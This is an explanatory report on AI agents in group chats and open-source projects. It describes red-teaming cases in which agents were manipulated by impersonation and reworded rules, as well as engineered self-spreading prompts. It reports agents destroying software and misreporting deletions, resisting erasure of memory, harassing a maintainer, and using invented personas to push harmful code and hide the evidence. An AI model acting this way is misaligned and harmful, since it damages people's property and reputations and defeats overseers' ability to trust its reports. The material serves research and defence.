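Natalie Shapira, the paper's first author, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then mentioned on Discord that the secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept asking, it offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved this twice, and Ash wiped the email client on its machine.

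Ash's owner, Chris Wendler, found the email containing the secret still in the mailbox on the provider's website, although Ash had said it was gone. Nobody had asked Wendler about the reset, and he had to reinstall the software by hand.

Shapira wanted the email gone and approved the reset, while Ash came up with the drastic method and misreported the result. Ash also lacked a working delete function, and with one it would probably have deleted only the email. The case is worrying for groups because a member with no authority over the agent could get it to damage its owner's property, and because the agent's report was wrong.

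### Pressure to forget and to leave

Ash also published an account of its first week emailing people at the lab and named six researchers in it without their consent. One of them objected in the public Discord channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name, a reasonable remedy, but he rejected this and kept demanding more. Ash removed the researchers' names and details of their work from its memory files, showed him the changes, and finally agreed to leave the server.

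The agent couldn't leave the server because only an administrator could remove it. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but responded again whenever someone new addressed it. It also turned away members who had nothing to do with the complaint, so one person's pressure affected everyone who used the agent.

Ash first offered to delete its main memory file, but then refused, calling the demand disproportionate and saying it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent". The researcher had no authority over Ash, and an agent that let any member erase its memory would be easy to sabotage. The refusal therefore may not be a case of resistance to intervention, meaning anything that keeps an agent's influence going after someone tries to correct or remove it. After more than an hour, Wendler told Ash that it was on its own server and could kick out anyone who wanted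 it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

### Rules that one member could rewrite

Another researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him for running the Discord server. Ash kept a link in its memory to the document, which the researcher could still edit. He later added his own rules, including a list of banned members. Ash removed Shapira and others from the server because of that list. It also emailed Flux, trying to manipulate it into shutting down.

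At first Ash refused about half the time to act on the new rules. The researcher reworded them after each refusal, and eventually Ash followed them all. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash explained it and gave them the link without being told to. This could have extended the researcher's influence to Jarvis, though Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis acted on the rules.

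One member could change Ash's rules overnight without anyone's approval, though the other members could easily have thought the group had adopted them. He decided whom to ban, but Ash could remove people only because it had permission to manage the server. Without that permission, the same rules would have led Ash to send some strange messages and emails, but it couldn't have removed anyone.

### An accusation sent to every contact

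On 19 February, after the two weeks were over, Shapira impersonated Wendler and told Ash that a fictitious person was trying to harm him and all Jews. She asked it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list. According to a label on the published log, it contacted more than 52 agents. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, but Moltbook had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

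Within minutes, several people asked Shapira about the message. Some recipients evidently wanted to check it with a person, as one would hope. Shapira and colleagues don't say whether any of the agents repeated the accusation. Ash got a false story into many inboxes at once, but it's unclear whether the story would have spread further.

Ash was also accused of theft. At Wendler's request, it had written a Moltbook post about the day of the email reset. Another agent on the site then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing Shapira's password, although she had given Ash the password and asked Ash to delete it.

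### Refusals and warnings

The agents also passed quite a few tests. One refused to publish a fake system notice telling other agents to hand over identifying information and spread false news. Ash refused to send an email under a forged address, even when Shapira insisted it was a harmless exercise.

The agents Doug and Mira both rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They were right to reject it, but their check was poor because they asked the owner's Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor in control of that account would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both had relied on the same check.

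In the most encouraging case, Shapira asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira did it. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and, without being asked to, warned Mira that Shapira had made the same request to both of them, apparently to find out how their systems were organised. Mira agreed and said it would refuse such requests from Shapira in future.

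Like Ash's false accusation, Doug's warning was a judgement about a person's reputation that one agent passed to another, though Doug's happened to be correct. Readily accepting such warnings makes an agent safer when they are true, but it also makes the agent easier to turn against an innocent person, so the group needs a way for the accused person to answer.

### What remained after a correction

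The project also published records of what three of the agents wrote to their files. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counts 707 edits by Ash, Doug and Mira in 22 days, about 32 a day, including 71 to the long-term memory file, MEMORY.md.

Deleting information from these files did not always keep it out of the agent's answers. After Ash had deleted the researchers' names from the files, it told a second researcher in a private conversation that it knew the man who had complained. The earlier conversation was still in the text that the model received. Ash explained this correctly, but it had already claimed that the record was gone, so the explanation sounded like an excuse.

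A researcher caused the most serious change to Ash's memory by posing as its owner, Wendler, in a new private channel. Ash overwrote the files that held its memory, persona and records of people, took the name Amber and gave the impostor administrative access. Less than a week earlier, Ash had refused to delete MEMORY.md for the researcher who complained about his name, but such refusals protected its memory only if it could recognise its owner.

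The Agents of Chaos website shows three complete versions of MEMORY.md from around the takeover. One is from 4 February, and the other two are from the impostor's session, ten minutes apart. In the last one, the agent is still called Amber and the impostor still controls the contents. The agent got its original name, Ash, back in a separate recovery session, but the site has no complete version of the file from that session. Someone may have repaired it with smaller edits or directly on the machine. Readers can't confirm from the site that all of the impostor's text was removed.

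| Problem | Correction | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| An email with a secret | Ash wiped its email client | The email on the provider's server |
| Researchers' names in Ash's memory | Ash removed them from its files | The names in an open conversation |
| An impostor's changes to Ash | Ash got its name back | Possibly some of the altered memory |
| Mira's willingness to move files for a non-owner | Mira promised to refuse in future | No record of the promise that Shapira and colleagues could find |

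The last row matters because a persistent agent can lose good advice as easily as it keeps bad instructions. Shapira and colleagues found that memory between sessions was generally fairly unreliable, so Mira's promise may have lasted only until the conversation ended.

An agent, its owner, and anyone who could persuade the agent to make an edit could change what it remembered. The person who wrote the constitution no longer needed to persuade Ash after the first day, because he controlled a document linked in Ash's memory. Owners were in the best position to check what an agent's memory contained, because they controlled the machine. Other members had to rely on the agent's own account, which was sometimes wrong.

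### Twenty people looking for failures

These cases can't show how often an ordinary group would run into such trouble. Shapira and colleagues were trying to cause failures to find out what could go wrong, and a single success was enough for that. They did not try to estimate failure rates. Several people had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't record every unsuccessful attempt.

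The set-up also made failures more likely because it went against the OpenClaw developers' advice on untrusted users and let the agents run any command on their machines. A careful operator would not allow all this, but people who add an agent to a group chat for fun may be less careful.

Ash, which ran on Kimi, was responsible for most of the failures that affected other members, while Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude, provided two of the better examples of caution. This was not a fair comparison of the models, because the agents had different owners and the researchers did not give them all the same tests.

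### How much the agents did by themselves

Shapira and colleagues write that people initiated most of the agents' actions and provided most of the high-level direction. In each of the cases about secrets, bans and accusations, a researcher had set the aim. The agents contributed some of the methods, such as the email reset, and added a few things nobody had requested.

Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux offline. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking. When the researchers later set up such an exchange on purpose, Ash and Flux continued for about an hour and then stopped their own scheduled jobs. During that hour they also designed a coordination protocol, although the researcher had only told them to answer each other and given them an opening question about coordination.

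The Agents of Chaos website makes the stronger claim that Ash wrote a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, and that Doug and Mira wrote a long essay on how autonomous agents think, without a prompt from any researcher. The agents may have decided to write those particular texts without being asked. But an owner's instruction to use spare time productively, or an earlier conversation about the subject, could also lead to an essay that nobody requested. Checking the claim would require the full text that each model received before it began to write.

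Shapira and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this either. They say Ash published the researchers' names autonomously, and they connect this to the email incident. But in their account of that incident, Ash posted about it because its owner had asked for a summary. These may have been separate posts, though the paper doesn't make this clear.

### Timing as a sign of human prompting

Moltbook had the same problem on a much larger scale. It opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. Within days, international news outlets were covering posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans or declared humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this content came from people.

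Li used OpenClaw's heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site at intervals of at least four hours, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. People who tell their agents to post can do so at any time, which makes the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts, and another leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the first has a coefficient of variation of about 0.2 and the second about 1.4. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. *The Moltbook Illusion* excludes comments from the calculation because agents often comment in reaction to something.

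The data covered 22,020 agents, but only 7,807 had posted at least three times, the minimum for a score. Of these, 26.5 per cent looked autonomous, 36.8 per cent looked human-prompted, and the rest fell in between. Li had no posts whose origin was certain, and so could only compare the scores with indirect signs. For example, agents with irregular timing posted more promotional material and more often belonged to X accounts with no followers.

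The method can underestimate human influence. Marta's Thursday message to Jonas came from a scheduled task, so a series of such messages would look autonomous even though she chose the aim and the time. Regular timing suggests that nobody prompted each post, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the agent's instructions.

The CoV measure can also overestimate human influence. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and operators had to reconnect their agents afterwards. An agent that posted every four hours before and after the shutdown would have one gap of about 48 hours. With ten four-hour gaps as well, its CoV would be about 1.6, so the agent would count as human-prompted. In describing the calculation, Li doesn't mention excluding this gap.

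Li found that 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and took this as confirmation that people were behind them. But many of these agents may have scored as irregular because the shutdown had interrupted their posts, which weakens one of the study's main checks.

### The origins of six viral stories

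Li traced six popular themes to the first post or comment that contained certain keywords. None came from an agent with clearly regular timing:

| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post about it |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular (CoV between 1 and 2) |
| Crustacean religion | Very irregular (above 2) |
| Cryptocurrency | Very irregular (above 2) |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) |
| Secret language | Too few posts |
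| "My human" | Too few posts |

The method classified the origin of only three of the six viral stories as human-prompted, so Li's conclusion that the stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" is stronger than the table supports. The evidence for human prompting is strongest for the religion and cryptocurrency posts. The shutdown alone could not raise the score above 2 for an agent that otherwise posted every four hours, but it could explain a score between 1 and 2, as for the consciousness post.

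The keywords are another weak point. The first "consciousness" post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which doesn't sound much like the claims that made the news. A score also covers an agent's whole posting history, so it can't show whether a person prompted a particular post.

Moltbook supplied the phrase "my human", so neither operators nor agents needed to invent it. The platform's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

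Some of the activity was also plain manipulation. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments, almost all on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li reasonably concludes that one person controlled all four. Li also cites an investigation which found that people could post as any agent through the site's unsecured database, so a post might not involve a language model at all.

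Despite these problems, the study is a good reason not to treat the famous posts as evidence of what agents do when left alone. But it doesn't show that the agents would never have produced such posts without prompting.

Li also reports that human influence halves after about 0.65 steps down a chain of replies. But the calculation relies on features such as length, and replies became shorter at almost the same rate whether the first post seemed autonomous or human-prompted. This could be because comments are usually shorter than posts. To find out whether an idea survives as agents pass it on, researchers need to track that idea through the replies.

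### Ideas that agents pass to each other

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with AI agents and no human members. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that causes agents that adopt it to spread it to others. The researchers gave one agent such an idea and had a language model rewrite the starting text over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. The results therefore show what someone could achieve by designing an idea to spread.

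In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and one of them promoted an idea such as protecting whales or AI supremacy over people. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted another agent as infected only if its memory file at the end clearly advocated the idea. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, abandoned their work to plan software for translating whale sounds. They did not adopt AI supremacy, but agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash did. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones.

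Ideas also spread less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest. To study longer chains, the researchers had agents meet in pairs and cleared their conversations after each meeting, so only their files carried over. If an infected agent passes an idea on in a fraction p of its meetings with uninfected agents, it needs more than 1/p such meetings, on average, for the number of infected agents to grow.

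How often agents passed on an idea depended heavily on where they had saved it. In tests with ideas that asked agents to carry out an action, agents that had saved the text in SOUL.md, the persona file that the software loads every time, passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings. Agents that had saved it in another file did so in 17 per cent. By the formula, an agent in the first group would need about two meetings to infect another agent, and an agent in the second group would need about six.

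Ideas also changed as they spread. A message about AI rights turned into a vague promise to take the next mind seriously, and one about American dominance became concern for the Linux software the agents ran on. The texts that survived best contained instructions to copy them exactly. The seeds people shared on Reddit had a similar advantage, since pasting a seed copies it exactly, even if the model's answer is new.

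The evolved texts also resembled the Spiral Personas in style. They often mentioned consciousness, persistence and resonance, whatever idea they were meant to spread. But a language model wrote the variations, so the style may reflect what models tend to write when asked for something contagious. The resemblance doesn't show that an idea needs this style to spread.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every action-based text they tried and warned the other agent instead. But newer or more capable models weren't always safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these texts as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task spread the ideas less, mostly because they got distracted. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all infections, even when the researchers tried to evolve texts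 to get past it. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the idea from their files, much as Doug had warned Mira.

The researchers also built a local copy of Moltbook, where agents had to spread ideas through public posts. The same method failed there. The agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts distracted them, and reposts diluted the idea. Only a version that relied partly on a conventional computer virus spread moderately well, and only on Gemini 3 Flash. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start a mind virus but no evidence that any had been very successful.

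## Agents that escalated against people who refused them

Many of the failures on the Discord servers began with a researcher trying to provoke an agent. In the same month, February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun got into a dispute with a software developer who had only turned down its code on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Anyone can propose a change (a "pull request") to an open-source project. The project's maintainers, often volunteers, accept or reject it in a public discussion that works much like a group chat.

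### A rejected change to Matplotlib

Matplotlib is a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. According to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*, the agent submitted its pull request on 10 February, with tests suggesting the new code was about 36 per cent faster. Willison (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request.

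Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's code was refused because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing the task than doing it himself would have taken, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would have turned down the same code from a person.

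The agent researched Shambaugh and, on 11 February, published a roughly 1,100-word post on its own blog accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It linked to the post in the GitHub discussion and, Willison reports, added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Shambaugh says the agent made up some of its facts.

Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) preserves a second post by the agent, also dated 11 February. In it, the agent called its response "personal and unfair" and promised to read projects' policies before contributing, though the first post stayed online.

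Shambaugh describes the attack as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software by damaging his reputation. He also uses the word "blackmail", which seems wrong because the agent shamed him publicly without threatening to first. The attack didn't work on him. He already knew that an AI agent had written the post, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come to his house. But he didn't know who was running the agent.

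### What the operator had asked for

The operator came forward anonymously about six days later. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post quoting the operator's statement. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It was supposed to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes and blog frequently about its work. It also managed its own scheduled reminders to check GitHub for replies.

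The operator said they gave the agent very little guidance. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied having ordered the attack or read it in advance. They said that when the agent told them about the angry reactions, they replied only that it should act more professionally. They didn't explain why they left it running for six days after the attack.

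The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that holds an OpenClaw agent's persona. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not back down when it was right. The only real rule, according to the file, was not to be an asshole or leak private information. The file didn't mention retaliation, but an agent with these instructions is more likely to treat a rejection as a fight than one instructed to respect the maintainers' decisions.

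It isn't clear who wrote all of this. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI text. OpenClaw's default persona file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. The operator said they didn't know when the lines about free speech and not backing down had appeared. They also said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, so it may have picked up ideas there.

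### How much a person directed

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent or prompted it in an ordinary chat.

Some of his evidence comes from the agent's public activity. In a post also archived by the AI Incident Database, he reports that it worked for 59 hours without a real break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. No person could have kept this up alone, and the long posts appeared too quickly for someone to have researched and written them by hand.

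The activity on GitHub is good evidence that software did the work, but it hardly helps show whether the operator ordered the attack. The activity would look the same if the operator had typed a one-line instruction and left the agent to carry it out. The timing of posts on Moltbook has the same limitation. Shambaugh has to rely on weaker signs that the operator was innocent, such as the apology, the lack of further attacks and the operator's decision to come forward.

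The statements are also not fully consistent. The agent wrote on GitHub that, after the incident, it had received guidance to work things out with maintainers and not waste tokens arguing. The operator remembered only the remark about being more professional. In the same comment, the agent seemed to claim that it had deployed itself, so Shambaugh is right not to rely heavily on it. The operator's statement, as Shambaugh quotes it, includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is almost certainly missing, which reverses the meaning of the sentence.

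The messages between the operator and the agent, together with the earlier versions of SOUL.md, would settle most of this, but nobody has published them. Researchers could also replay the GitHub discussion many times, with this persona file and with the default one, and count the attacks. But the operator had switched between models from several companies, and we don't know which model wrote the post.

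Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the operator ordered the attack, because both possibilities are bad. Either people can now easily use agents to harass others, or agents can start harassing people without being told to. One reader of his blog objected that it matters a lot, since operators can pass off deliberate abuse as a machine's mistake. The reader has a point, because an operator who ordered the attack needs to face consequences, whereas one who only neglected the agent might have prevented the attack by reading its posts before they were published. But even by their own account, the operator gave a combative agent a blog and told it not to ask before replying.

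### How other people reacted

The maintainers locked the discussion after it went viral, but people kept arguing elsewhere. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. Readers who had seen his account or the whole GitHub discussion were less likely to side with it.

He takes this as a sign that the post was persuasive. He may be right, but his estimate isn't a systematic count, and some of these people probably already disliked the rule against AI contributions. One commenter on his blog argued that the maintainers should have judged the code on its performance and that the agent was the real victim, which someone could think without believing anything the agent wrote about Shambaugh.

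Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that an AI tool had produced them, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the retraction. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within a couple of hours of the story becoming popular on the forum Hacker News. People gave the agent's attack most of its audience. The agent's GitHub account was no longer active by the time Shambaugh posted about the operator.

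### False identities in a government test

Five months later, an agent put pressure on another maintainer, this time without revealing that it was an AI. It was taking part in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to solve a problem inside a simulated network. The researchers ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet, which nobody had authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions:

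| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

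This was an attempt at manufactured consensus, because one agent posed as several people to sway the maintainer. The operators of the fake accounts on Telegram and X had planned their personas themselves. AISI had asked only for a solution to the challenge, and it reports that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues had described coordination among personas with little human direction as a future development. This agent coordinated its personas without a human plan, although one agent with a few false names is far from a swarm.

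The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it didn't think models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it seem impossible to solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge.

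The table is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Without the first agent's misconduct, there might have been fewer than ten such runs.

### Replaying the decision

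AISI had a full record of what the agent read and did, which is missing from the Matplotlib case. Researchers could therefore go back to a point before the attack and let different models continue. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models.

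The choice of model therefore made a large difference, even with the same instructions and situation. The 83 per cent figure applies only from that point in the transcript, after the agent's first attempts had failed, so it is consistent with most fresh runs with Mythos 5 staying within bounds.

To test whether the agent thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, AISI edited the summary of the agent's work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that going ahead would cause harm, but did so anyway. It also justified attacks by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated, but never made the opposite mistake.

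AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favours conclusions that let it carry on. A model that was just confused might be expected to make mistakes in both directions. But a model that has learned to expect simulations whenever it is tested would also make one-sided mistakes, and it might treat a note that the person is real as part of the exercise. The behaviour is no safer for the maintainer if this is the cause, but the possibility makes it harder to predict what the model would do in an ordinary group chat, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

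MJ Rathbun became hostile after a refusal, whereas AISI describes nothing like anger in the Mythos 5 agent, which took more serious actions because milder ones had failed. A moderator who looks only for insults would have noticed MJ Rathbun but might have missed the Mythos 5 agent. The Mythos 5 agent's behavior is closer to Ash's on Discord, where Ash wiped its email client to get rid of one message.

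### Whether an agent can make a group escalate

In both GitHub cases the agent itself escalated. An agent that made other group members more hostile or extreme would be a different danger. None of the incidents on Discord, Reddit, Telegram or GitHub is direct evidence that an agent drove a chat group towards violence. The closest is probably Ash's mass email, which accused a fictitious person of wanting to harm Jews. If the person had been real, somebody might have acted on the accusation. The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders usually can't read the private groups where one would occur.

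The experiments with AI colleagues give some idea of what might happen if an agent sided with the angriest member. In Song and colleagues' experiment, participants became more extreme when agents agreed with them, and in Lee and Lee's, participants who had some support at the start more often hardened their views on questions of value. So an angry tenant who gets regular support from Marta's agent might well become more certain. But these participants had no human companions to calm them down or egg them on, and the experiments didn't measure hostility.

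Johnson and colleagues' experiment with the voice agent Lisa did include a second person, and it suggests the opposite, because people whom Lisa sided with sometimes made a point of supporting their partner. But the pairs knew each other and had little to fight about. Someone who finally has an ally in a chat full of strangers arguing about rent may be less considerate.

There is better evidence that an AI given a suitable job can reduce division, as the Habermas Machine did. But its job didn't involve taking sides, so we can't infer much from it about an agent whose operator wants a quarrel, or one with MJ Rathbun's persona file.

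Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaded people to give a few more pence to charity, a much smaller action than joining a confrontation.

A direct test would randomly assign real groups to receive an agent that backs the most extreme member, an agent that only summarises, a human confederate who posts the same messages as the partisan agent, or no added participant. The last condition is essential because members can push each other towards more extreme views without an agent, an effect called group polarisation. Suppose anger rises from 5.0 to 5.6 on a ten-point scale in the groups with no added participant and from 5.0 to 6.4 in the groups with the partisan agent. The agent would then account for 0.8 points of the rise, and the members for the other 0.6. Comparing the partisan agent with the human confederate would show whether it mattered that the messages came from an AI.

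Such an experiment could measure insults, private opinions and harmless actions such as signing a complaint. It couldn't measure violence, both for ethical reasons and because too few cases would occur. Suppose one in 100,000 members of angry groups became violent within a year, and an agent doubled that rate. In a year-long study with 10,000 people in each condition, the expected number of cases would be 0.1 without the agent and 0.2 with it, so there would most likely be none in either condition.

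### Why simulated groups can't answer this

Researchers could replace the people with language models, which would cost little and avoid hurting anyone. They could simulate thousands of tenants' groups, add an agitator to half of them and count the threats.

A simulated tenant has no home to lose and can't go to prison, so when it writes "I'll be there on Saturday", it faces none of the risks that keep most angry people at home. Its safety training may stop it from threatening anyone, which would make the group look calmer than a human one. Or the model may just be repeating the many accounts of groups becoming extreme in its training data, in which case the simulation adds no new evidence about people.

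The results also depend on the model, as they did in Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests of which ideas agents adopt and in Ashery and colleagues' attempts to overturn agents' conventions. If an agitator succeeds in a simulation with one model and fails with another, a researcher needs data from people to tell which result is accurate, and would then hardly need the simulation.

Running more simulations makes the estimate for that model more precise, but it doesn't make the model any more like a tenant. Simulations are still useful for finding out what agents do to other agents, and for choosing which agitator's messages to test carefully with volunteers. They can also expose a dangerous agent before it interacts with people. If MJ Rathbun's operator had run a few dozen simulated rejections first, the agent might have written its attack on a simulated maintainer instead of a real one.

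## Safeguards that platforms and group administrators can apply

Some operators never test their agents, and others want them to cause trouble. Platforms and group administrators can intervene when an agent joins, while it takes part, when it stores what it has read, and when it has to leave. Some measures run in the platform's software, so an operator can't simply ignore them. Others are written rules, which help only if somebody notices a breach and the platform acts.

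### Labels, registration and consent

Reddit puts an "App" label on accounts that use automation in permitted ways. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced its bot policy on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that developers can register their bots to get the label, which appears on profiles from 31 March. On Telegram, every bot's username has to end in "bot", and the owner can't change the username later.

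Both labels are in use and place almost no burden on honest operators, but they only cover agents whose operators set them up as bots. The Zurich researchers used ordinary Reddit accounts, and an OpenClaw agent on WhatsApp posts through its operator's own account. Telegram also has a "Secretary Mode", which lets a bot answer private messages on behalf of a person who has connected it to their account.

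Labelling AI agents would not be enough, even if every operator did it honestly. People who knew that their colleagues in a chat were AI agents still shifted what they wrote towards those agents' politics. Readers can learn from a label that software wrote a message, but not who instructs the software, what it remembers about them, or whether three bots that agree with each other belong to one operator. A fuller label could name the operator and list their other bots in the group, making it easier for readers to count three such bots as one opinion. This is only an idea so far, and it would not stop a bot from posting too much.

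Registration gives the platform somebody to hold responsible. Developers create Telegram bots through an official tool called BotFather, and Discord (2024) requires developers to give users a way to report problems and to review those reports. A contact like this might have helped Scott Shambaugh, who did not know who was running MJ Rathbun while the agent kept going for six days. The platform could pass on a complaint without revealing the operator's name, so the operator need not lose much privacy. But a Telegram bot's owner can permanently transfer it to another user, who then has access to its messages. Tenants who accepted a bot because they trust Marta might not trust its next owner.

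Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has gone much further. Under WhatsApp's *Business Solution Terms*, companies can't use its business platform to offer AI assistants as their main product. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) explains that since 15 January 2026 the company has permitted general-purpose assistants on the platform only in the European Economic Area, Brazil and Türkiye, where the law obliges it to. This keeps out many agents, including useful ones and competitors of Meta's own assistant, but it doesn't cover an agent like Marta's that uses a personal account.

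Somebody also has to agree to the agent's presence. Discord requires bots to get permission before starting any process on behalf of a user or server, and to describe accurately what the permission is for. On a server, an administrator will usually give this permission, so other members may not learn of the agent until it first speaks. One Team Agent user at Google similarly complained about private messages that nobody on the team seemed to have agreed to.

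Telegram's "Guest Mode" lets any member mention a guest bot in a group without adding it. The bot receives that message and, if it is a reply, the message being replied to. The bot can respond once and gets no chat history or member list. But whoever wrote the earlier message has no say in whether the bot receives it.

Asking every member for consent is realistic in a chat of twelve tenants, but on a server with thousands of people, one refusal would deny everyone else the bot. Administrators of large groups could instead announce an agent before adding it, explain what it reads and stores, and keep one channel free of it. Some of Team Agent's users set up chats without the agent for themselves, though a channel open to everyone would be less likely to split the group.

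### Checking that a person is there

Reddit also announced human verification for accounts that look suspicious. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes Huffman as saying this will happen only in "rare" cases, when Reddit detects signs of automated posting. The account's owner has to verify with Face ID or a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on a device. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

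A passkey shows that somebody with the right device was present when it was used, but not who writes the next hundred comments. It also doesn't show whether the same person runs thirty other accounts, which is the bigger problem for manufactured consensus.

Proof of personhood is meant to let a platform limit each person to one account without learning anyone's name. An organisation checks each person once and issues them a single credential. When the holder opens an account, their phone proves to the platform that it has a valid credential and produces a code. The code is always the same for that person on that platform, so the platform can detect a second account, but other platforms can't match it with their own codes. Reddit is considering World ID, a service run by Sam Altman's company that scans people with an orb-shaped device, but hasn't adopted it. Reddit's chief executive, Steve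 Huffman, said he wants a solution in which "account information, usage data, and identity never mix".

In their *Science* article on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues say stronger proof of who is behind an account is among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive. But they warn that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules might also deter bots but harm dissidents and whistleblowers. The researchers suggest letting verified people post anonymously, rechecking them periodically, and charging a symbolic fee.

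A limit of one account per person would have made the fox8 botnet much harder to run, because its operator would have needed 1,140 people's credentials. A fee of one dollar a month per account looks weaker, because the 3,634 automated accounts that DFRLab found in occupied Ukraine would have cost about $3,600 a month, which a government could easily afford. A charge for each new account would at least make replacing blocked accounts more expensive.

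### What a bot can read

Telegram adds bots to groups in "privacy mode" by default, so they receive only commands meant for them, replies to their own messages, and service notices. OpenClaw's mention rule is weaker because the software still saves other people's messages as context, even when the rule stops the agent from replying. If the tenants' chat had been on Telegram and Marta's agent had been an ordinary bot in privacy mode, the agent would not have received Jonas's remark about not wanting to speak alone. Privacy mode would have prevented that private message more simply than any other measure in use.

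Discord has a similar restriction. According to *You Might Not Need a Privileged Intent*, a bot without special permission can read its own messages, direct messages to it, posts that mention it and most replies to it. Developers who want their bot to read more have to apply. In *Getting Started with Privileged Intent Review*, Discord warns that "My bot needs message content" is not a justification. Developers have to explain what the bot does with the messages, why a command wouldn't work instead, and how long they keep any data.

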